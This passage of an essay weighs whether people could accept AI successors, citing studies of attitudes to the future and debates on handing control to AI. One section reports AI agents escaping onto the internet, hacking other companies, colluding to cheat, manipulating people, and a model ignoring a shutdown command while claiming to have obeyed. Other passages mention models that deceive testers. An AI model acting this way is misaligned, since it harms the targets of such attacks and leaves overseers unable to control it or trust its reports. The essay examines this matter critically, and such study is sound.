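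This is one speaker's impression, and the futures he describes are unusually strange, but some experiments fit it. Hillman, Antoun and Hauser (*The Improvement Default*, 2023) asked 275 Americans how things had changed during several historical periods of decline. One question was about the happiness of Romans between 210 and 410. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, people who saw only the dates averaged 4.53, a slight improvement. Those who also read a short hint, such as "the decline and sacking of Rome", averaged 3.71, a slight decline.

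In another experiment, 393 people read about a fictional city called Avalon. Some learned nothing about whether it was getting better or worse, while others read good news, bad news or both. The researchers had checked beforehand that the good and bad news were equally powerful.

| What people read about Avalon's recent history | Average rating (4 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Good news only | 5.57 |
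| Nothing | 4.93 |
| Good and bad news | 3.57 |
| Bad news only | 2.84 |

People assumed that Avalon was improving when they knew nothing about it, but balanced news made them think it was declining. Any detailed description of the future is likely to contain things a listener likes and things they hate, so the same effect could explain the reaction Hanson describes. However, both experiments were about the past. When Hillman and colleagues told people that racial equality in America had stalled or declined, those people rated the previous 20 years less favourably than others did, but their forecasts for the next 20 were no different.

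Other research suggests that people are not always optimistic about the future. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* cites studies in which people in the United States, Canada, France and Britain expected more bad events than good ones in their country's future, though they were optimistic about their own futures. These people presumably do not wish for different successors, so optimism can't be the only thing that reconciles people to the future.

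Learning that a disruptive future may be close also has less effect than Hanson's remarks suggest. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. But a date is much less vivid than a description of daily life, so this is only a weak test of Hanson's claim.

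People may also be calm because they expect their descendants to agree with them. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans about their own opinions and what other people would think later. Among those who wanted legal abortions to be easier to get, 91% thought more Americans would favour this in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted abortions to be harder to get. The same tendency appeared for every topic in the study, including climate change, President Trump and soft drinks. Across their studies, it was strongest for views that people considered objective.

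*The future of values* argues that if past trends continue, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors. If values have been moving towards ours for two thousand years, we have no reason to expect them to stop changing once they reach ours. History can still lead people to expect that the next generations will be even more like them, because past generations abandoned one belief after another that we find repellent.

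A woman who accepts the people of 2300 because she expects to agree with them has not accepted a difference in values. But not everyone expects future people to agree with them. Nearly half of the people who wanted abortion to be harder to get expected the other side to gain support. The study did not measure how they felt about future Americans, but it seems unlikely that many of them wished for a different population.

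### How people feel about a future they cannot change

People can also accept their successors because they have no choice. In a forum post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that nobody decided to replace hunting and gathering with farming, or to follow it with large states and widespread slavery. He argues that no generation really chooses the future as long as competition or chance has so much influence. He does not find this reassuring about AI, because how little choice we have is separate from how bad the result will be. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by hunter-gatherers' standards.

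People sometimes view a change more favorably once they are sure they cannot avoid it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, had 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and they liked the idea more than did students who read only about safety. Others read that the change would probably happen but still needed a vote, and they liked it less than the safety-only group did. Both effects came from students who drove often.

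A second experiment, with 258 Americans, tested reactions to a ban on using phones while driving. People who thought the ban was certain cared less about using their phones, while people who thought it had even a small chance of failing cared more. A ban in India had neither effect. These are small studies of minor restrictions, and Laurin and colleagues suspect that people would not come to accept something abhorrent, such as a law that let the state arrange all marriages.

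Laurin later found similar changes outside the laboratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. Americans, including those who had preferred another candidate, also became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his first inauguration.

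People can start adjusting to a change before it happens. In *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) varied how likely each candidate seemed to win the 2000 American election, and found that people who cared about the outcome rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely. But the strength of such effects varies with the issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, while the legalisation of same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

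Speed limits are very different from the values of one's descendants. But for most of history, older generations were almost certain to lose control of those values, and this may have made it easier for people to think well of them. That would explain why people accept their descendants' values, but it would not show that they are right to do so.

Some people who feel powerless never come to like what they expect. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, use the term "AI resignation" for young people's sense that AI is inevitable and overpowering, which can leave them feeling unable to affect the future. Someone who has merely given up does not accept the coming generations, even if they wait quietly, because they would still change the outcome if they could.

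### If people could choose their descendants' values

Most people have never had to find out which of these attitudes they hold. We would expect different behaviour under each of the three explanations if people could foresee their descendants' values and choose between possible populations.

| If acceptance is | On learning what descendants will value, people would | If they could choose between populations, they would |
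|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Stay as they are | Ignore values, or choose for other reasons, such as health |
| Conditional on a minimum | Object only to descendants who fall below it | Rule out those descendants and care much less about the rest |
| Ignorance or powerlessness | Grow uneasy about many ordinary differences | Choose descendants who agree with them |

People's discomfort with controlling their descendants could hide these differences. Someone who longs for people in 2300 to be devout might still refuse to make that choice for them, because they think nobody should have that power.

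Parents have more control than most people over what their descendants value. Hanson says in his 2012 comment that parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success". They take children to church or keep them away from it, and some pay for religious schools, though often as much for the discipline or exam results as for the doctrine. But parents can do this and still accept their children, since a mother who sends her son to a Catholic school doesn't want a different boy in his place.

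Choosing an embryo is different because it determines which child will exist. Companies offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, but no test can predict which embryo will grow up to share its parents' religion. A closer comparison is the case of Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple in Maryland. Around the turn of the century, they asked a friend with several generations of deafness in his family to be their sperm donor because they hoped for deaf children who would share their culture. They also said they would welcome a hearing child.

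Deafness is not a value, and one couple's choice can't show what most parents would do. But religious parents might behave the same way if an embryo test for piety existed. They might choose the embryo most likely to become a believer and then, if the test proved wrong, love their atheist daughter without wishing for a different child. Their choice of embryo would suggest that their acceptance depended on shared values, even though they would go on to accept a daughter who didn't share them.

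We will always be in the same position toward the people of 2300 as parents are toward a child they have not yet conceived. Parents' acceptance of their living children is therefore weak evidence of what we would do if we could choose the values of that century. Most of us would probably rule out a cruel or loveless population, but it is much harder to guess whether we would also insist on people who shared our politics or religion.

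Researchers could test this by describing several future populations in equal detail, with values ranging from close to the participants' own to very different. They would tell some participants that nothing could affect which population came to exist, and others that people today might still decide. Everyone would then say whether they wished for a different population and, separately, whether anyone should have the power to choose one. If acceptance depends on a minimum of decency, wishes for a different population should rise sharply once the people described become cruel or stop caring about one another. If acceptance depends on ignorance about the descendants, those wishes should rise steadily as the values grow more different, even when all the populations are decent.

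## Which grounds would carry over to AI successors

All the populations in such a study would be human. However strange their religion or politics, they would share our DNA and, unless they had altered themselves, most of our feelings. Some of the grounds for acceptance would apply to AI successors, some would apply only in part, and others would not apply at all.

### Descent without kinship

AIs have no DNA, so they have no genetic kinship with us. That alone is no great obstacle to accepting them, since adoptive parents accept children without it, and the people of 2300 will share very little of it with any one of us.

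AI successors would fully meet the condition of causal descent, because people would have made them, but this seems to matter only if the AIs also inherited something we care about. People also made the plastic in landfill sites, and nobody thinks of it as an heir, even though some of it may outlast humanity.

### Continuing an argument or repeating it

A model trained on human writing has inherited a record of our arguments. It would be an heir in MacIntyre's sense only if it solved problems those arguments left open while keeping some continuity with them.

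In mathematics, AIs can clearly finish work that people began. They have proved results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that such breakthroughs have convinced insiders that superintelligence is close. An AI that proves a theorem people spent their careers on has finished their work, which is what Scheffler's cancer researcher hoped her successors would do.

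A new moral view is harder to judge than a proof, because a computer can't check it. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, argue that today's models follow norms without understanding them well enough to produce similar ones. Training is also a poor substitute for persuasion. When a company adjusts a model until it stops defending a view, nobody has given it a reason to abandon that view, so the process looks more like the conquerors' schools than the missionaries' debates.

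Like AI models, human children learn many of their values before they can assess them, so what matters is whether they can later criticise what they were taught. A model would show the same ability if it found a flaw in the moral views it learned in training and convinced people who had missed it. Until models do this regularly, cultural continuity with AI successors is only partial.

### Raising an AI and missing one

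In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. Mossakowski and Grass develop this idea into "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which people gradually give up control over a developing AI until they negotiate with it instead of constraining it. Mossakowski and Grass think that permanent control would be wrong once an AI had plausibly gained moral status, and that it might provoke the rebellion it was meant to prevent.

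Good parents loosen control as a child grows up because they have seen how the child behaves. But Mossakowski and Grass themselves cite research showing that AI models can recognise when someone is testing them and deceive strategically. A teenager who drives carefully only when her mother is in the car will probably get caught before long. We have much less experience of catching an AI, and missing the deception could do far more harm. Even if the parenting worked, only the few people who did it would have spent years caring for the AI.

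Ordinary users become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. The same month, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired.

These attachments are real, but they are a weak basis for accepting AI successors. The people who missed GPT-4o wanted the model they knew and did not welcome its successor, as Frankfurt and Velleman would expect of anyone who loves something. They also had not raised the model as parents raise a child. The care went mostly from the model to them, through its listening.

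Parental partiality is also hard to find in the case of AI successors. An engineer who spent years on a model might think of it as hers, but everyone else would feel at most what they feel for a neighbour's child. Even where people did feel partial towards an AI, that would be a reason to look after it but not to let it govern.

### What AIs might feel

Whether shared nature carries over depends on whether AIs are conscious. If they feel nothing, a world that contained only AIs would have even less of value in it than the world of the loveless people of 2600, who could at least enjoy a meal. Even conscious AIs might feel nothing like love or grief.

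Many people expect conscious AIs to exist eventually. In the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), both the typical AI researcher and the typical member of the public thought it more likely than not that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), about one in five American adults in 2023 believed that some AI was already sentient.

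We have to rely mostly on opinion, because an AI's behaviour is such poor evidence of what it feels. When Fore people in New Guinea matched a sad face to the story of a dead child, the result was informative because they had had little contact with outsiders from whom they could have learned the association. A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of grief, so it could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any.

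### Good opinions and bad conduct

We can at least investigate whether AIs share our values, and judging by their responses, the answer looks encouraging. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes AI models as already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", and would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

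Models' behaviour in 2026 is less encouraging. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems.

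Yudkowsky and colleagues say that an Anthropic system manipulated people in a similar incident in July. Models can also misreport what they have done. Mossakowski and Grass cite experiments in which a language model ignored a command to shut down and claimed to have obeyed it.

People also fail to live by their values, as the sons who drove drunk presumably did. But if a model reports following an instruction that it didn't follow, we have little reason to rely on what it reports about its values.

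| Ground | Would AI successors have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Mostly not | Some people are attached to particular models, not to AIs in general |
| Parental partiality | Mostly not | Only developers could plausibly see an AI as their own |
| Genetic kinship | No | AIs have no DNA |
| Causal descent | Yes | People made them, as they made every other artefact |
| Shared nature | Unknown | Nobody can yet tell whether AIs are conscious or what they would feel |
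| Cultural continuity | Partly | They extend our mathematics, but we can't yet say the same of our ethics |
| Similarity of values | Partly | They express familiar values but don't reliably act on them |

Comparing AIs only with our own children, to whom nearly every ground in the table applies, would be unfair. The first two grounds don't apply to the people of 2300 either, and the third barely does. The main difference is that those people will share our nature, and AIs may not. They will probably also share more of our culture and values than AIs will, although Hanson would dispute that.

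### Alexander's conditions for a successor

Scott Alexander contrasts two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay on Earth or die out. These successors remember us fondly, argue about politics and make art that we could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could regard something like the first future as basically fine, and he asks what makes it so different from the second.

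He answers that the successors should be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about things like art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect these qualities to come automatically with intelligence. Any machine with a goal would study physics, because physics is useful. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI optimised for a single purpose might have no use for it.

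Alexander also doubts that people will preserve these qualities by merging with AIs, as Moravec and Minsky hoped. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects the same to happen with human-AI combinations.

Individuality is the least obvious of Alexander's conditions. He worries that millions of copies of one model might form something closer to a hive mind than a nation. This matters partly because friendship, argument and love all need more than one party. OpenAI's runaway agents may have come closer to meeting this condition than he expected, since Yudkowsky and colleagues say the agents debated, pressured one another and anointed leaders. The agents were also cheating at the time, so a society of distinct AIs is not necessarily good.

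Even if AIs met every condition, Alexander would have a reservation about their replacing us by force. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill us and take the earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and we might be able to stop them with a computer virus. He thinks we should, and that this would be no more prejudiced than Native Americans' wish not to be wiped out by English colonists. In his view, beings have rights to life, liberty and property even when someone more impressive comes along. He would therefore be most willing to accept AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

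The last condition, the ban on force, protects the people who are already here, while consciousness and curiosity make a future worth having. A successor could meet one kind of condition and fail the other, as the aliens do.

### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects replacement even by AIs that would be better than us. She agrees that a definition of value requiring biological bodies would be hard to defend, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

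Her reason is agent-relative. She doesn't claim that an impartial observer ought to prefer humans, any more than she expects you to prefer her family to yours. But she thinks most people share her preference for human descendants, so they can cooperate to protect it.

Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement in humans if each generation endorses the next and no generation is replaced at a particular moment. Chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into us gradually. She contrasts this with chimps who farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, and the chimps helped produce them, but they did not evolve from the chimps.

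She might even accept an extremely fast version of the gradual process. If someone uploaded her family and simulated thousands of generations on a computer, she might be content for the last generation to come out and repopulate the world, provided that everyone in between had really lived, because she values children for themselves rather than for the grandchildren they produce. This suggests that she objects more to a break in the line of descent than to the lack of a biological body.

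One reader of the post said that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. This is a fair reply to Panickssery's remark that biology built her preference into her, since biology can explain a preference without justifying it. Still, most of us can understand where our love for our families came from and remain glad to have it, which few people can say about an urge to hurt their opponents.

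The same reader would want to meet any successor first, to learn whether it brought him the kind of joy he feels watching a child play and learn. He thought people might one day create beings more lovable than humans. If they did, people who knew those beings could well become attached to them. But as with the 14-year-old girl's unborn child, an attachment we would form later is no reason to create them now, let alone to give up our own descendants for them.

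### A fallback if humanity is dying out

Panickssery makes one exception. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça examine that possibility in detail.

They suppose that climate change or a series of incurable viruses is slowly driving humanity towards extinction. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if the rest of the universe contains no sentient life, our disappearance might remove all the value there is, so we should try to save some of it. They propose humanoid robots that would learn our most important characteristics by imitating us and should be at least conscious or rational.

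Someone would have to choose which human characteristics to pass on. Because an emergency might leave no time for everyone to agree, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest leaving the choice to an algorithm. But people would still have to decide what the algorithm should look for, and they could disagree just as bitterly about that, for example about whether the robots should pray.

Alexandre Erler worries in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that this plan accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing the catastrophe. He grants, however, that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible.

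The plan works less well if the threat is an AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot successors might stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that if people had friendly AIs able to do that, those AIs could presumably save the humans too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed us might be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had good descendants as well as bad ones. Erler finds this unlikely. The standard fear is that a system people built as a tool will pursue its goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. We have little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities we would want in an heir.

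Lavazza and Vilaça disagree with Erler mainly about consciousness. They think rational successors without conscious experience would still preserve something, even if only a store of human knowledge for visiting aliens. Erler thinks few people would choose extra years of life if they had to spend them unaware of anything, like a sleepwalker, even if they became superb pianists. A world of unconscious machines that kept improving at science and chess also seems to him to have little value.

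Erler is convincing about how much would be missing from a world of unconscious machines, but if the alternative is an empty planet, the machines would not take anyone's place. We would give up little by sending them out with our libraries, and somebody might one day read the books. Conscious successors would be worth much greater sacrifices. Erler also distinguishes "malignant" extinction, in which everybody dies, from "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears because its members have all survived as something else.

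Someone can want AI successors in this situation and still accept human descendants. A couple who can't have children may leave their house to a friend, but that doesn't mean they would have preferred the friend to a daughter.

### Handing over control on purpose

Other people would give AIs control while humanity is alive and well. Critics call this view "handoverism", and it became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills reported in Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AIs, and that executives at rival companies objected. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

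Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Connor Williams explains why he doubts the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). He also cites one writer's estimate, based on impression rather than a survey, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

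The case for handing control to AIs rests on their potential virtue and intelligence rather than on kinship. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could become much more virtuous than people, because people can design them to be good, whereas evolution was indifferent to whether we were. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that develop before a parliament could meet. The AIs in charge should keep examining their moral views and revise them when they find good arguments. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so we have probably made some too, and an AI with our present values fixed in place would repeat them.

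Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that AIs were not scheming before handing anything over to them. The AIs would also need to have stable preferences, be good at philosophy (perhaps as judged by professional philosophers), and have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company. Today's models are not ready by these standards, as their behaviour in 2026 confirms.

The argument also depends on guesses that possible futures differ greatly in value. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a future guided by a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Suppose the best future is worth 100. The unguided one, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, is then worth less than 1. A handover with a 2% chance of the best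 future and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be worth 2, which is more than keeping control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, but figures like these make almost any alternative to human control look attractive. They also measure value from no particular person's point of view, and Panickssery declines to choose on that basis.

In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that a handover would leave people comfortable but unable to govern themselves or decide their civilisation's direction. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She quotes Alexander as writing that if we had a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and ours. Teslo asks how we could ever be satisfied that it was fully aligned.

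Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already hand power to elected representatives and don't let children vote, and that humans could keep the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the AIs. The last reply is that most future minds will probably be digital, so refusing them political rights would exclude far more beings than a handover would.

The comparisons with representatives and children are imperfect because voters can remove a representative and children grow up, but a handover to AIs might be impossible to reverse, even if the AIs promised to step down on request. One reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warned that human institutions would probably atrophy even if nobody dismantled them. After a century without making an important decision, people might no longer know how to run a country.

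Letting humans keep the solar system is a more serious offer, and many people might accept it. But they would need some way to enforce the agreement against far more powerful beings.

Alexander's condition of individuality helps show a different problem with the argument from numbers. Before giving votes to AIs, we would have to decide whether a billion copies of a model were a billion citizens or one. People take about 18 years to produce a new voter. If every copy had a vote, a company could start a billion copies in an afternoon and gain a billion votes, about one for every eight people on earth.

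Keeping control may still be hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks AI companies know how unpopular a handover would be but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligent AIs. If he is right, people who want to keep governing themselves have to object to building such AIs as well as to the handover.

### Following people and displacing them

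Bentham's Bulldog compares handing the world over to AIs with handing it over to the next generation. People expect to disagree with later generations, yet they let those generations take over and would oppose any attempt to lock in today's values forever. Some utilitarians add that every generation is completely replaced by new people, so replacement by AIs would be nothing new.

The comparison leaves out what the living lose. Suppose people can vote from 18 and die at 80, so each has a say for 62 years and then gives way to others who get 62 years of their own. Now suppose AIs take over every important decision in 2045. A woman who died at 80 in 2044 has lost none of her 62 years, but a boy born in 2027 turns 18 just as the AIs take over and loses all of his, as does everyone born after him.

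Even a gentle AI takeover would displace living people and their children, though AIs that killed people would take far more from them. A new human generation takes over from people who have already had their turn, and who are often its members' own parents. A grandmother can dislike how her granddaughter will vote and still be glad that the girl will be able to vote.

AIs could also follow humanity without displacing anyone, if everybody freely decided not to have children and AIs inherited the earth after the last person died of old age. But people would have to be nearly unanimous. If even a few thousand couples wanted babies, those babies would have as good a claim to the future as any earlier generation had. The AIs would then have to share the planet with them, or someone would have to stop them being born. One reader of Panickssery's post thought that a society might come to regard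 having an unenhanced child as abuse. A ban on such children would displace people without killing anyone, as Panickssery's llamas displaced the chimps.

Following also takes time. Human generations overlap for decades, so the old can teach the young, argue with them and get used to them. Under the forecasts that trouble Teslo, people would have only months to do this with AI successors.

### What the public wants

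Most Americans seem to dislike even the futures that AI companies regard as a success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults.

| Opinion | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
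| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

The second figure differs from the last two because some people who want humans to make all the major decisions would still let AI advance, and some would allow superintelligent agents to exist. These people accept the existence of AIs but object to being governed by them.

The answers fit with other surveys. In five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In the 2023 survey on sentient AI, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Alexander and Erler both treat consciousness as close to essential in an AI successor, but the 2023 survey suggests that it wouldn't make the public more welcoming. People may fear that a sentient AI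 would want things for itself, or they may not want to create something that can suffer.

These polls measure willingness to build AIs and give them power, which is different from acceptance. Respondents were also imagining AIs they had never met, and people predict their feelings badly in such cases, as Karen Robards did before she got to know her son. None of the polls asked people whether, if no more children were going to be born, they would rather leave the earth to conscious AIs or to nobody.
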